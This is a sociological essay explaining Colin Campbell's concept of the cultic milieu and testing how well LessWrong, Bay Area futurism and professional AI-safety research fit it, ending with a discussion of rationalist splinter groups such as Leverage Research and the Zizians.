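# Colin Campbell's cultic milieu and the rationalist and AI-risk communities

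## What Campbell meant by the cultic milieu

Colin Campbell, a British sociologist at the University of York, introduced the cultic milieu to the sociology of religion in his 1972 essay "The Cult, the Cultic Milieu and Secularization". The term covers all of a society's deviant belief systems, together with the practices, institutions, people and media that go with them. A belief is deviant in this sense if the religious or scientific authorities of the time reject it, regardless of whether it is true or dangerous. Campbell had in mind spiritualists, occultists, faith healers and believers in alien intelligences. Other writers have since applied the idea, or at least its vocabulary, to very different groups. These recently include the rationalist community, a movement for better reasoning that formed around the website LessWrong and often concerns itself with the risks of advanced AI.

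Throughout his essay, Campbell uses "cult" as sociologists of religion do, to mean a small, loosely organised and usually short-lived group with deviant beliefs. Anthropologists use the word for devotion to one god or saint within a larger religion, as in the cult of Mary, and in everyday speech it means a group that controls its members. In *Cult*, an entry for the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Campbell later complained that careless use by the media, and by opponents of particular groups, had made the sociological sense increasingly difficult to use.

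### The problem Campbell inherited

That sense goes back to the German scholar Ernst Troeltsch, whose *Social Teaching of the Christian Churches* appeared in English in 1931. Troeltsch distinguished three types of Christian thought: church religion, sect religion and mysticism. The first two each had a matching form of organisation. Sociologists of the early twentieth century understood a sect as typically a Protestant group that had broken away from an older church in search of something stricter and more intense (Lewis 2013, *Free Zone Scientology and Other Movement Milieus*). Mysticism, or "spiritual and mystical religion", had no matching form of organisation. Its followers were extreme individualists who felt bound together in an "invisible church". At most they gathered occasionally in small, informal groups that did not last.

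In 1932 the sociologist Howard Becker called those groups "cults", stressing that their members' beliefs were private and the groups loosely organised. Sociologists adopted the label but forgot that Troeltsch had been describing a kind of religion with beliefs of its own. They came to call any loosely structured group a cult if its beliefs departed from religious or secular orthodoxy.

This left the cult as a sort of failed sect. A sect claims sole access to the truth and demands commitment, so an investigator can identify its boundaries, write down its doctrine and count its members. Cults have blurred boundaries and beliefs that keep shifting. According to Ejerfeldt's summary of the 1972 essay in his survey *Sociology of Religion and the Occult Revival*, Campbell doubted that the methods sociologists used to study sects could ever produce a proper theory of cults.

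### From the cult to its surroundings

Campbell concluded that sociologists might learn more by studying the milieu in which cults form than by studying individual cults. He observed that individual cults are unstable and soon disappear, but new ones form as fast as the old ones die. Members also move from one group to another. Cults must therefore exist in surroundings that readily produce new ones but do little to keep any one of them alive. In a passage that Lewis reproduces, Campbell described these surroundings as "continually giving birth to new cults, absorbing the debris of the dead ones" and forming new generations of people who are prone to join. He therefore saw the milieu as a constant feature of society.

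Successive groups form a milieu only if the members, books and ideas of defunct groups turn up again in later ones. Turnover alone does not establish that a milieu exists, because unconnected founders, each starting from nothing, could also produce a steady supply of new groups.

Some of the best evidence for such traffic comes from Sutcliffe (2017), who traces the history of seekers in *Seekership Revisited*. He finds the roots of the New Age movement in Rosicrucian, Theosophical, Spiritualist and UFO circles between the 1920s and the 1950s, although most commentators date the movement to the counterculture of the 1960s. These circles supplied later groups with both practices and ways of interpreting them. Peter Caddy, for example, grew up in a Methodist family, moved among Rosicrucians in the 1930s and went on to found the Findhorn community in Scotland, one of the centres of the New Age.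 Sutcliffe describes a fair number of people like Caddy, whose movement between groups supports Campbell's argument.

### What belongs to the milieu and what holds it together

Campbell called the milieu a broad, deep and historically rooted cultural underground. *The Individual Religiosity in Colin Campbell Studies* (Fadeev, 2023) summarises its components as unorthodox science, alien and heretical religion, and deviant medicine. Campbell's own list of its "worlds" includes magic, psychic phenomena, lost civilisations and nature cure. In his encyclopedia entry, he describes the milieu more generally as the point where deviant science meets deviant religion. Religion is only part of the milieu, so a person could enter it through a diet or a theory about Atlantis without any religious interest.

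A common opponent helps unify this mixture. People who hold deviant beliefs know that the authorities reject them, and this gives them a sense of common cause with others in the same position. They are hostile to orthodoxy but, in Ejerfeldt's word, "ecumenical" towards one another, and they borrow freely from each other. A spiritualist, for example, has little reason to defend the boundary between spiritualism and faith healing.

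People in the milieu also read and hear the same things, through what Campbell described as an overlapping network of magazines, pamphlets, lectures and informal meetings. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), a study of conversion to a small millenarian group on the American West Coast, gives an example. A young plywood worker, whom the study calls Elmer, had subscribed to *Fate*, *Flying Saucers* and *Search* before he met the group. None of these magazines belonged to the group, but they had made him familiar with a range of occult ideas.

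The last unifying element is what Campbell called the ideology of seekership, the outlook of people who find conventional answers inadequate and treat the search for truth as a personal quest. People in the milieu share this outlook to different degrees. Campbell distinguished adherents of a particular cult from seekers who pass through, and Ejerfeldt reports a third group, consumers, who only buy horoscopes and paperbacks.

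Campbell suggested that the milieu does more than hold rejected ideas. In his view, it also brings in foreign ideas, combines old ideas into new ones, and may even renew ailing orthodox belief systems. He compared it to a gene pool that increases a society's capacity for cultural mutation. His contemporary, the sociologist Edward Tiryakian, gave Mesmer's "animal magnetism", a forerunner of hypnotism, as an example of an idea that moved out of the fringe. The concept of the milieu has to allow for such changes, since what counts as deviant can change within a few generations.

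### Why secularization might help

The essay's title also mentions secularization, a term Campbell used in two senses. In the structural sense, it means that religious institutions lose power and influence. He thought this had clearly helped the milieu, presumably because a weakened church can do little to suppress heresy.

In the cultural sense, secularization means that rational, this-worldly thinking displaces religious belief. Campbell was not convinced that this would eliminate the cultic milieu, even though a science that can displace the doctrines of established churches should displace belief in spirit mediums more easily. He wrote that the processes that had cut back established religion might have let "hardier varieties" flourish, and that the result might be "a society centred on a blend of mysticism, magic and pseudoscience".

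The surveys that Ejerfeldt assembled give this some support. In a small study of the London suburb of Islington, published in 1970, four students found that 58 per cent of weekly churchgoers were "very unsuperstitious", while people who called themselves religious but stayed away from church were much more inclined to superstition. The students concluded that churches actively restrain superstition. If they were right, interest in astrology should rise as churchgoing falls. Australian figures are consistent with this, since 19 per cent of people without a religion followed their horoscope at least sometimes, against 9 per cent of regular churchgoers. But in a French survey of 1963, atheists were the group most opposed to astrology, as one would expect from secularization in the cultural sense. Losing a religion evidently affects people differently, and Campbell's forecast was a possibility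 rather than a finding.

### Two pictures of the seeker

Lofland and Stark had proposed the term "seekership" seven years before Campbell used it, as one of seven conditions that together lead to conversion. On their account, a convert first suffers from long and acute tension, has a habit of seeing problems in religious terms, and comes to regard himself as a seeker. He then meets the group at a turning point in his life, forms an emotional bond with one or more of its members, and loses or neutralises his attachments outside it. Finally, intensive daily contact turns him into an active worker for the cause. All 15 converts on whom Lofland and Stark had full information fitted this account.

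They defined seekership as "a floundering among religious alternatives", meaning that a seeker was open to many views but failed to embrace any of them. One of their subjects went to Religious Science in the morning and to a fundamentalist service in the evening.

Campbell objected to this in his encyclopedia entry. He argued that describing seekers in terms of floundering and failure assumes that a religious person ought to settle on one faith, an assumption that comes from Judaism and Christianity. A seeker is likely to see some truth in every alternative, so moving from one doctrine to the next counts as progress, as it does for a student who finishes one course and starts another. Campbell traced this attitude to Troeltsch's mystics, who held that all religions express the same underlying experience and so could treat the truth of one as no threat to another.

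The disagreement was less sharp in 1972 than Campbell later made it sound. His essay defined the seeker as someone with a "problem-solving perspective" who finds conventional religion inadequate, and both parts of that definition already appear in Lofland and Stark. He also thought that many seekers had "lost sight of their original aim" and had come to value seeking for its own sake. Sutcliffe groups this judgment with the older view of seekers as confused. The essay's new claim was that seekers share an ideology and have institutions that sustain it. Campbell added that the same quest could extend to non-religious explanations, and even to health or worldly success.

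### How people joined a UFO group

In the autumn of 1975 more than thirty people in Oregon abruptly left home after attending a lecture on flying saucers. The speakers were a middle-aged man and woman who called themselves Bo and Peep. They promised eternal life in the "literal heavens", with transport by spaceship, to anyone who would give up friends, family, job and possessions and overcome all human emotion. Newspapers speculated about brainwashing. (The group later took the name Heaven's Gate.)

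Balch and Taylor (1977), in *Seekers and Saucers*, explained the episode using Campbell's concept. The two sociologists joined the group shortly after the Oregon meeting without revealing who they were. They travelled and camped for seven weeks with several of the "families" into which Bo and Peep had divided their followers. Six months later they traced 37 former members, each of whom suggested others, and interviewed the 31 who agreed to talk.

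They found that the group recruited people in a way Lofland and Stark's model does not allow. Over seven months it attracted perhaps 150 followers, more than 100 of them at just four meetings. A talk usually lasted 15 or 20 minutes. Interested listeners came to a second meeting and had to decide within days whether to join, usually after less than six hours' contact with members. Members did not press them and often refused to answer practical questions about food or money. After one meeting, nine recruits had four days to reach a post office 800 miles away, where they would find directions to the camp scribbled in the Zip Code book, and all nine reached the camp. Almost nobody had formed a friendship inside the group before joining, and once there, members were supposed to avoid friendships as "too human".

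Balch and Taylor argued that Bo and Peep's message won recruits because they were already at home in the cultic milieu. They already believed in reincarnation, psychic powers and flying saucers, so they saw the message as a new arrangement of familiar truths. Many had friends who encouraged them to go. Most had few ties and few possessions to lose, and one man who sold his house for five dollars said it had been easy. In the milieu, seekers earned respect for trying to learn and grow. Balch and Taylor therefore described seekership as a social identity that people learn from one another, even from their parents, and rejected the image of the seeker as disoriented. One member's mother, for example, had been an avid follower of the psychic Edgar Cayce.

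They denied, for the same reason, that the recruits had converted in any strict sense. A convert looks back on his old life as a mistake, whereas these people called the group the next logical step. They left it just as smoothly. As members lost faith, they stopped talking about spaceships and began to talk about how much they had grown, and all 31 looked back on the experience as a good one. Balch (1980) similarly argued in *Looking Behind the Scenes in a Religious Cult* that members of a millennial UFO cult changed their behaviour dramatically by learning a role quickly, without needing to change their personalities.

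The study is strong evidence against the idea that emotional bonds must come first, but it is weaker as an account of why particular people joined. Everyone interviewed had left the group, and ex-members who value "growth" have an obvious motive for finding it in a serious mistake, although Balch and Taylor could check what they heard against seven weeks of observation. The study also didn't compare members with seekers who attended a meeting and went home, and most of the later meetings produced little but heckling or polite questions. The milieu explains how a stranger's message could sound plausible to some of the audience, but it doesn't explain why only some of those listeners joined. Bonds may also affect whether people stay, since new members were most likely to drop out in their first week, usually because they were lonely or missed the people they had left behind.

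### How far the concept stretches

For thirty years scholars used the concept mainly for alternative spirituality. Then Kaplan and Lööw (2002) reprinted Campbell's essay in *The Cultic Milieu*, a collection on "oppositional subcultures". They had been struck by the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization, where trade unionists, anarchists, clergy and environmentalists marched together. Their contributors applied the concept to racial, religious and environmental movements, and also examined the watchdog groups that oppose them. The openDemocracy article *Cultic milieus and the extreme right* recounts how the book brought Campbell's term to scholars of the extreme right, though Campbell had shown no particular interest in neo-Nazism. Some of these scholars now use it to explain how activists give their politics a higher, quasi-spiritual meaning.

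Extending the concept to political opposition loosens it. Campbell defined deviance by what religious and scientific authorities rejected, and he thought the people they rejected tolerated one another. Political radicals are not generally known for such tolerance. Lewis runs into the same difficulty with Satanists, who are quarrelsome and prone to splits. He also shows that one can find a conservative Protestant "milieu", with bookshops, rock concerts and a steady output of new churches, by applying only some of Campbell's criteria. Applied that selectively, the criteria would fit almost any setting. Campbell returned to the subject in a chapter on "the need for theoretical revision" in *The Shape of Spirituality*, edited by Houtman and Watts (2024).

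Seekership is open to a similar complaint. The sociologist Margit Warburg argued in 2001 that nobody can reliably tell seeking from not seeking, and that "conversion" is the sounder concept. Sutcliffe replies that non-seekers are easy to find, because many people belong to a religion through family or ethnic ties, or stay committed to one. He cites a Jehovah's Witness in Pennsylvania who filed a civil rights complaint because her employer required her to endorse a therapeutic model of "growth and change", which she said contradicted her faith. To make the concept firmer, he redefines seekership as a habitus, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for a disposition that people pick up by copying those around them until it feels natural.

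That answers Warburg as far as religion goes. Sutcliffe then weakens his own case, because he wants to find the same disposition in people who retrain for a new career or build up a network of contacts, and at that point it is hard to say who is not a seeker. The safer course is to decide, before looking at any particular network, what a non-seeker in it would be like. The same discipline is useful for the rest of the concept, especially for a case as far from Campbell's own as the rationalist community. His definition and his argument together yield five conditions:

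1. Deviance: the religious or scientific authorities of the time reject the beliefs in question.
2. Plurality of beliefs: many belief systems exist side by side, and the people who hold them tolerate and borrow from one another.
3. Shared communication: the same publications, meetings and other media reach people across the boundaries of particular groups.
4. Seekership: participants find conventional answers inadequate and treat the search for truth as a personal quest, which may take them through several groups.
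5. A steady turnover of groups: small groups keep forming and dissolving, and their people and ideas pass into later ones.

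## How well rationalist and AI-risk networks match the definition

The rationalist community and AI-risk networks grew partly out of transhumanism, the view that technology should overcome human limits such as ageing and death. In 1991 a transhumanist group centred in California, the Extropians, started an email list (*The Politics of Transhumanism* describes their principles). They founded the Extropy Institute a year later and held their first conference in Sunnyvale in 1994. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the computer scientist Hans Moravec told the audience that robots would inevitably supersede humans. Another speaker, Eric Drexler, promoted nanotechnology and cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

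In *Rat Traps*, Han traces rationalist writing to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor, launched LessWrong in 2009 as a separate forum for "applied rationality". Its foundational texts are the Sequences, a long series of his essays. Yudkowsky also works on the dangers of AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The institute was earlier called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the transhumanist term for the moment when machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. The AI-risk networks now extend well beyond LessWrong, to campaigners, university researchers and staff of AI companies.

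### What scholars of religion call these networks

Scholars of religion have mostly studied what people in these networks believe and hope for. In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who knew it was possible and did not help create it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying that the post had psychologically harmed some readers. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler relates the argument to older religious ones and treats the expectation of such a superintelligence as "implicit religion", a religious pattern among people who regard themselves as secular. She has also compared fears about AI with apocalyptic movements. In *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, Singler and Eiviler (2025) liken the factions in the AI debate to believers who work in the present and believers who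 await a coming age.

Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, argues that transhumanism gives religious hopes such as immortality a secular form and expects salvation from technology. She also finds in it the typical features of a new religious movement (a recently founded religion), including charismatic leaders. Mercer and Trothen, in *"New" New Religious Movements*, think that transhumanism as a whole probably isn't an organised movement of this kind, because it lacks clear boundaries and central authority, but that smaller groups such as the Turing Church and the Church of Perpetual Life arguably are. *Religious Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement* (2024) applies a model of how new religions succeed to another of these groups, the Mormon Transhumanist Association. The paper assumes that the association is a new religious movement, so it isn't evidence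 for that classification.

These terms either describe beliefs or classify groups, whereas Campbell's term describes a social environment in which people, beliefs and media circulate. Apocalyptic beliefs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a network a cultic milieu. Mercer and Trothen come closest to Campbell when they describe a loose movement with small religious groups forming inside it, although they use different terms.

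Scholars seem hardly ever to have applied Campbell's term to rationalists. *New edge* (Zandbergen, 2011) uses the term in its history of New Age spirituality. Following the historian Wouter Hanegraaff, Zandbergen writes that the counterculture gave way in the 1970s to a cultic milieu that "became aware of itself" as New Age. Her subject, which she calls New Edge, is the high-tech expression of that spirituality. She did twelve months of fieldwork among technologists, artists and spiritual seekers in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2005 and 2008, before LessWrong existed. *The Magus of Silicon Valley* (Asprem, 2020) approaches transhumanism through a single futurist, Ray Kurzweil, and the themes of immortality, apocalypse and god-making.

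Bloggers have been more willing to make the comparison. One rationalist blogger argues that the community attracts the same type of person as the cultic milieu but doesn't belong to it, because its members read economists and historians rather than UFOlogists. If so, rationalists could meet Campbell's condition about seekers but not those about beliefs and media, which is a good reason to test each condition separately.

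### Deviance

The Extropians were a fringe group by most standards. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) described them as "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" who wanted to develop every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. As late as 2012, Tirosh-Samuelson put the number of transhumanists at about 5,000 worldwide. She also cited several Christian theologians who accused transhumanists of hubris.

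Even so, some transhumanists had powerful positions or friends. Tirosh-Samuelson mentions two enthusiasts for human enhancement who held influential posts at the US National Science Foundation, and the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology links many leading figures at companies such as Google and SpaceX with transhumanism. Such influence doesn't show that scientists accepted the ideas, but it weakens the case that transhumanists were a persecuted underground.

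Concern about AI has moved much further. Singler and Eiviler write that it began in small groups of technologists and philosophers, became an academic field with its own institutions and funding, and then entered policy discussions at the highest level. In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of prominent people in AI signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

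In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legal limits on his own industry, including outside testing of advanced models and government power to block risky training. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

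The poll is weaker evidence here than the 2023 statement, because Campbell measured deviance by what the authorities reject, and a belief can be both popular and deviant, as astrology is. The statement's signatories include recognised authorities on AI. They agreed only that the risk deserves priority, however, and some views within the AI-risk networks go much further. Yudkowsky, for instance, proposed in *Time* magazine that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international moratorium. The general concern is no longer deviant in Campbell's sense, but the most drastic conclusions drawn from it are still heavily disputed.

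Cryonics has had no comparable success, and *Religious Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement* reports that it "has not taken off". A rationalist who fears AI and has arranged to be frozen therefore combines a belief that has become respectable with another that is still deviant, so deviance has to be judged separately for each belief. Whether fear of AI counts as deviant depends heavily on the year.

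Campbell also thought that rejection by the authorities gave people in the milieu a common cause. This is harder to find among transhumanists, who, as Mercer and Trothen point out, align themselves with mainstream science. That alignment is the transhumanists' own claim, and new religions commonly affirm science in ways that many scientists would not accept. But people who want scientists to agree with them are likely to care about scientific criticism, and they have less reason to ally with spiritualists or faith healers merely because scientists reject them all.

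### Plurality of beliefs

Rationalists have wide interests. Han found essays on the philosophy of language, decision theory (the formal study of how to choose well), drugs to improve thinking, cryonics, and how social status works. A guide to "spaced repetition", a memorisation technique, was more than 30,000 words long. A handbook on improvised theatre served as a reference on personal charm. Han also recalls a shared understanding that people could assemble their own political beliefs instead of adopting a ready-made set.

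Surveys give limited support to the idea that rationalists hold varied beliefs. In the 2024 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, a leading rationalist blog, about 35 per cent called themselves liberal, 30 per cent social democratic and 20 per cent libertarian. Han calls the survey the nearest thing to a census of the community, but it covers only readers of one blog who chose to answer. All three labels also belong to conventional politics, so the results are weak evidence of whether rationalists hold a variety of rejected beliefs.

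The community is also tolerant of unusual people. In a 2017 essay quoted by dubsartur in *Weird Internet Communities*, Sarah Constantin wrote that rationalists in Berkeley had in practice a core value of "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". Nobody has the authority to expel dissenters from the community as a whole. The LessWrong post *no rationalism is not a cult* suggests that rationalists could win respectability as the Mormons did, by defining their core values and setting up a formal leadership to discipline subgroups, but doesn't expect them to do so.

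Tolerating people is different from tolerating their beliefs. Campbell's seekers could see some truth in every doctrine, so they would feel no pressure to settle their disagreements. Rationalists, by contrast, generally hold that a question of fact has one right answer and that good reasoners should converge on it. They often cite a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976, which applies to two people who start from the same prior probabilities and use Bayes' rule to update them on evidence. If each knows the other's resulting probability for some claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal. Real people rarely meet these conditions, but because of the theorem, rationalists are more inclined to treat lasting disagreement as a sign that somebody has made a mistake.

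Rationalists also share a canon. Besides the Sequences, Han lists a few books they keep returning to, such as James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* and Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, and complains of a "citation circle" in which rationalist blogs mostly cite one another. Religion is largely outside the range of beliefs they tolerate. Singler found that the communities she studied set rationality against religion and derided religion.

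The mixture on LessWrong therefore looks more like a set of interests within one outlook than Campbell's side-by-side belief systems. Someone can accept cryonics, study decision theory and practise spaced repetition because each seems to hold up under the same kind of argument. LessWrong meets the condition for people but, at best, only partly for beliefs.

### Shared communication

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) calls LessWrong one of many "hubs" in a wider networked culture that discusses the explosive growth of AI. The study is itself an example of material moving between hubs. In March 2024 Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, held two long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, one about consciousness and one about the end of the world. He opened the first with a prompt that a user had posted on LessWrong,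 and for the opening of the second he drew on a prompt that the founder of Nous Research had shared on X. Nous calls itself an "AI accelerator company", while many people on LessWrong want AI to slow down.

People on opposite sides also talk to each other. In April 2024 Holly Elmore, the director of Pause AI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on the most advanced AI, asked on X what Janus, a pseudonymous experimenter, was doing with Claude. Janus had been coaxing the model into visionary and apocalyptic dialogues. One user compared Janus to the spiritual entertainer Alan Watts, another doubted that the work was science, and Roko, who posed the 2010 thought experiment, dismissed it as attention-seeking. Elmore complained of "mystery cult horror LARPing" (live-action role-play). After much argument she wrote that she had come to like Janus a lot, though she still didn't share Janus's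 outlook. The exchange is quite close to the ecumenical atmosphere Campbell described.

X is a weak test, however, because almost any two groups can meet there. The magazines that Lofland and Stark's plywood worker read were aimed at people with a taste for the occult. The Extropian email list, LessWrong and the blogs around it are closer equivalents to those magazines. They also reach people who belong to no group. Han, for example, followed several rationalist blogs for years without attending a meetup or joining the forum, much like the horoscope consumers in Ejerfeldt's account of the milieu.

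Han also describes rationalist prose as full of private jargon and written for readers who already know it. Even as the rationalist blogs multiplied, Han's well-read friends seemed unaware of them. This doesn't count against the comparison, since few outsiders read occult magazines either. The jargon is a bigger problem, because writing that only insiders can follow doesn't carry ideas from group to group. On balance, the condition holds for the wider culture of AI enthusiasts and worriers, and less clearly for LessWrong by itself. It is also becoming a less useful test for AI risk, since people can now learn about the subject from *Time* without encountering any of these networks.

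### Seekership

A seeker finds ordinary ways of thinking inadequate and makes a personal project of looking for better ones. A fair test needs some idea of who would not count as a seeker. In these networks, that could be an engineer who works on AI safety because a company offered an interesting job, and who sees nothing badly wrong with ordinary scientific training.

LessWrong has always appealed to the second kind of person. Part of the Sequences is called "How to Actually Change Your Mind", which reminded Han of Rilke's call to change your life. Another essay is titled "Tsuyoku Naritai!", Japanese for "I Want To Become Stronger" in Yudkowsky's translation. Prominent LessWrong members also founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops. According to the center's own description, which Read quotes in *the zizians and the rationalist death*, the workshops teach techniques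 for forming accurate beliefs, finding motives free of self-deception and "building the habit of getting things done". The Extropians had already made continual self-improvement through reason one of their principles.

This fits Campbell's picture of the seeker as a problem-solver who might also seek worldly success. But rationalists differ from Campbell's seekers in promising a skill that anyone can learn and, in principle, check against results, such as whether their predictions come true. They also expect to find the right answer, at least on particular questions, while Campbell thought that many seekers had come to value seeking for its own sake.

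Members' religious histories provide only limited evidence. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84 per cent of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only about 30 per cent came from families without religion, so a majority had apparently left their childhood religion. Leaving one religion differs from moving through several in search of truth, and the survey doesn't show whether these people had tried anything else before LessWrong or went on to something else afterwards.

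The best evidence of onward movement is anecdotal. The blogger who compared rationalists with seekers had long wondered why so many went on to become traditional Catholics, take up chakras or join the far right. Rationalists who move on in this way resemble Campbell's seekers, since they evidently kept looking after finding a method that was supposed to settle such questions. Without figures, nobody can say whether they are a substantial share of rationalists or a few memorable cases. Seekership as an outlook is still the condition that LessWrong meets most clearly.

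### Which network to test

Campbell's cultic milieu contains all of a society's deviant belief systems, so strictly speaking no single forum or profession can be the cultic milieu. A forum or profession can only belong to that milieu or resemble it on a smaller scale. How well the rationalist and AI-risk communities match the definition depends on which network one examines.

| Condition | LessWrong | Bay Area futurism | Professional AI-safety research |
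|---|---|---|---|
| Deviance | Mixed: AI risk is now respectable, cryonics much less so | Largely met | Mostly not met |
| Plurality of beliefs | Met for people, only partly for beliefs | Met | Not met in Campbell's sense |
| Shared communication | Partly met | Met | Mostly professional channels |
| Seekership | Largely met | Met | Not required |

Bay Area futurism matches Campbell's definition best. At the Mindstates conferences that Zandbergen studied, Zen meditators shared the stage with computer engineers, brain scientists and designers of virtual reality. Speakers discussed meditation, psychedelic drugs, brain implants and drilling holes in the skull as ways to reach a higher awareness. The participants had no common home or creed, and they were united partly by a sense of being subversive. They cultivated disagreement about what their movement meant while believing in an ultimate truth.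 These traits resemble the milieu Campbell described, which is unsurprising because the movement, known as New Edge, descends from the New Age.

LessWrong shares a region and some interests with this scene, but its membership is narrower and more aware of itself as a group. In the 2016 survey, the average age was 28, people assigned male at birth outnumbered those assigned female by about five to one, and roughly two-thirds of respondents were white. Members have a name for themselves, share a set of founding texts and regularly survey their community. If Hanegraaff is right that the New Age began when a milieu recognised itself as a movement, the rationalists are well past that point.

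Professional AI-safety research matches the definition least well. Its practitioners disagree about a great deal, as in any young science, and they can do the work without a personal quest for truth. But the research field and the rationalist community share members. Han, for example, counts the group that became Anthropic among the products of the rationalist world, and the same person may argue on LessWrong in the evening and run experiments at an AI company the next day. This overlap makes it easy to attribute the traits of one network to another. A critic who combines the deviance of the cryonicists of 1994, the seekership of LessWrong and the influence of today's AI companies is describing a milieu that never existed.

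The remaining condition to test, turnover, applies mainly to LessWrong and the people who gathered around it in the Bay Area. According to Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs have formed among them.

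## Whether the rationalist community breeds sects

Ozy Brennan, who investigated these groups for Asterisk in 2025, is a rationalist. Brennan spoke to ten people associated with groups in or near the community, and to others who knew its early years. The interviewees included former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. People who are often hostile to outsiders answered candidly because of these ties, but the sample came largely from Brennan's social circle.

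"Perhaps half a dozen" is therefore an insider's estimate. Brennan names three harmful groups and leaves others anonymous for privacy, adding that some of them seem to have done no damage beyond "bad takes". Brennan says most rationalists belong to no such group and spend their time on mutual support, gossip and vegan-friendly barbecues.

### Three groups that went wrong

Leverage Research was an independent organisation that set out to build a complete theory of psychology. Its "Connection Theory" was meant to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Members charted these connections and practised "belief reporting", in which they firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who reported while irritated that they didn't love their partner might end the relationship because of it.

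When the researchers noticed that the theory didn't explain everything, they turned to bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to believe that mental processes could pass between people through fleeting facial expressions and other subconscious cues. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time many became convinced that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. People had to work around colleagues' beliefs about magic even to decide whose turn it was to pick up the groceries. Leverage eventually broke into factions that fought each other with occult rituals. Brennan's interviewees didn't blame any one leader. They said that everyone in the worst research groups was both victim and perpetrator, while other groups stayed basically normal to the end.

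Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its members borrowed ideas from *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game about magicians who bend reality, hoping to cut through social norms and take charge of their lives. Brennan calls the camp's leader an alleged rapist and mentions violated sexual boundaries and coerced drug use. One interviewee thought the leader's ideology had done even more harm. The leader taught that people constantly deceive themselves and others, and that men act mostly to get sex and women mostly to get resources for their children. The interviewee took a long time to trust anyone again.

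The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists. Outsiders named them after Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, whom the authorities describe as their apparent leader. The authorities have linked the group to six deaths. In 2022 one member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and that December another member's parents were shot dead in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 the landlord was killed, and days later a border agent and another member died in a shootout in Vermont.

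Much of this is still before the courts. In February 2026, WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven members were in jail awaiting trial in three states. One of the Maryland defendants was later released on bail, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Member of Zizians group linked to deaths in several states bailed out*. California prosecutors have charged two people over the 2022 attack and a third, Maximilian Snyder, with killing the landlord. As of February, nobody had been charged with killing the couple in Pennsylvania. In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent and could face the death penalty. Her case was still at an early stage in July, when her lawyer complained that the government had shared only limited evidence in 18 months (Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing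 preservation of evidence*, 2026).

Prosecutors had not charged LaSota with causing any of the deaths when AP reported on her case early in 2026. She faced Maryland charges of trespassing and illegal gun and drug possession, a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive, and a charge of obstructing the Pennsylvania investigation. Her lawyers said she rejects the term "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. A federal judge ordered an examination of her mental competence at her own lawyer's request, although she appeared to oppose the request. In November she was to represent herself in the federal case, as Fenton reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026).

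### The causes Brennan proposes

According to Brennan, the Sequences seem to promise an art of thinking that will solve its students' problems and give them a part in shaping the future of humanity. Newcomers who take this literally are disappointed to find ordinary people whose techniques, Brennan writes, are no better than an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Some then look for an authority who will deliver the transformation they expected. Yudkowsky shows little interest in that role and has stayed out of efforts to organise the community.

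Distrust of ordinary experts makes the search riskier. Rationalists tend to think society is badly wrong about important things, and some conclude they must work everything out for themselves. Others realise they can't, and look for somebody who seems more right than the experts. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

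Rationalists also admire people who "take ideas seriously", which means working out everything that follows from a belief and acting on it, even if the action is strange or breaks rules. Brennan's main example is the Zizians' version of decision theory, under which one should always escalate when threatened. The usual reasoning behind this is that nobody gains by threatening someone who will never give in, so a reputation for fighting back prevents threats, even though any particular fight may be ruinous. This works only if the other side knows about the policy, so it can't deter a police officer at a traffic stop, who doesn't know about it.

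Many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary and attribute control to threats, isolation or lack of sleep. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs did the damage. If Snyder did what prosecutors allege, his case may support them, since he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog and nobody was in a position to deprive him of sleep. But Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians' inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. Former members of the other groups may also find it easier to say that an idea misled them than that a person controlled them.

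Isolation made bad ideas harder to correct. Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated and socialised among themselves, and the organisation provided meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis. Research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the saner ones couldn't act as a check on the rest. Other rationalists unintentionally added to the isolation by expecting people from Leverage to justify their employer at parties, so people from Leverage went to fewer of them.

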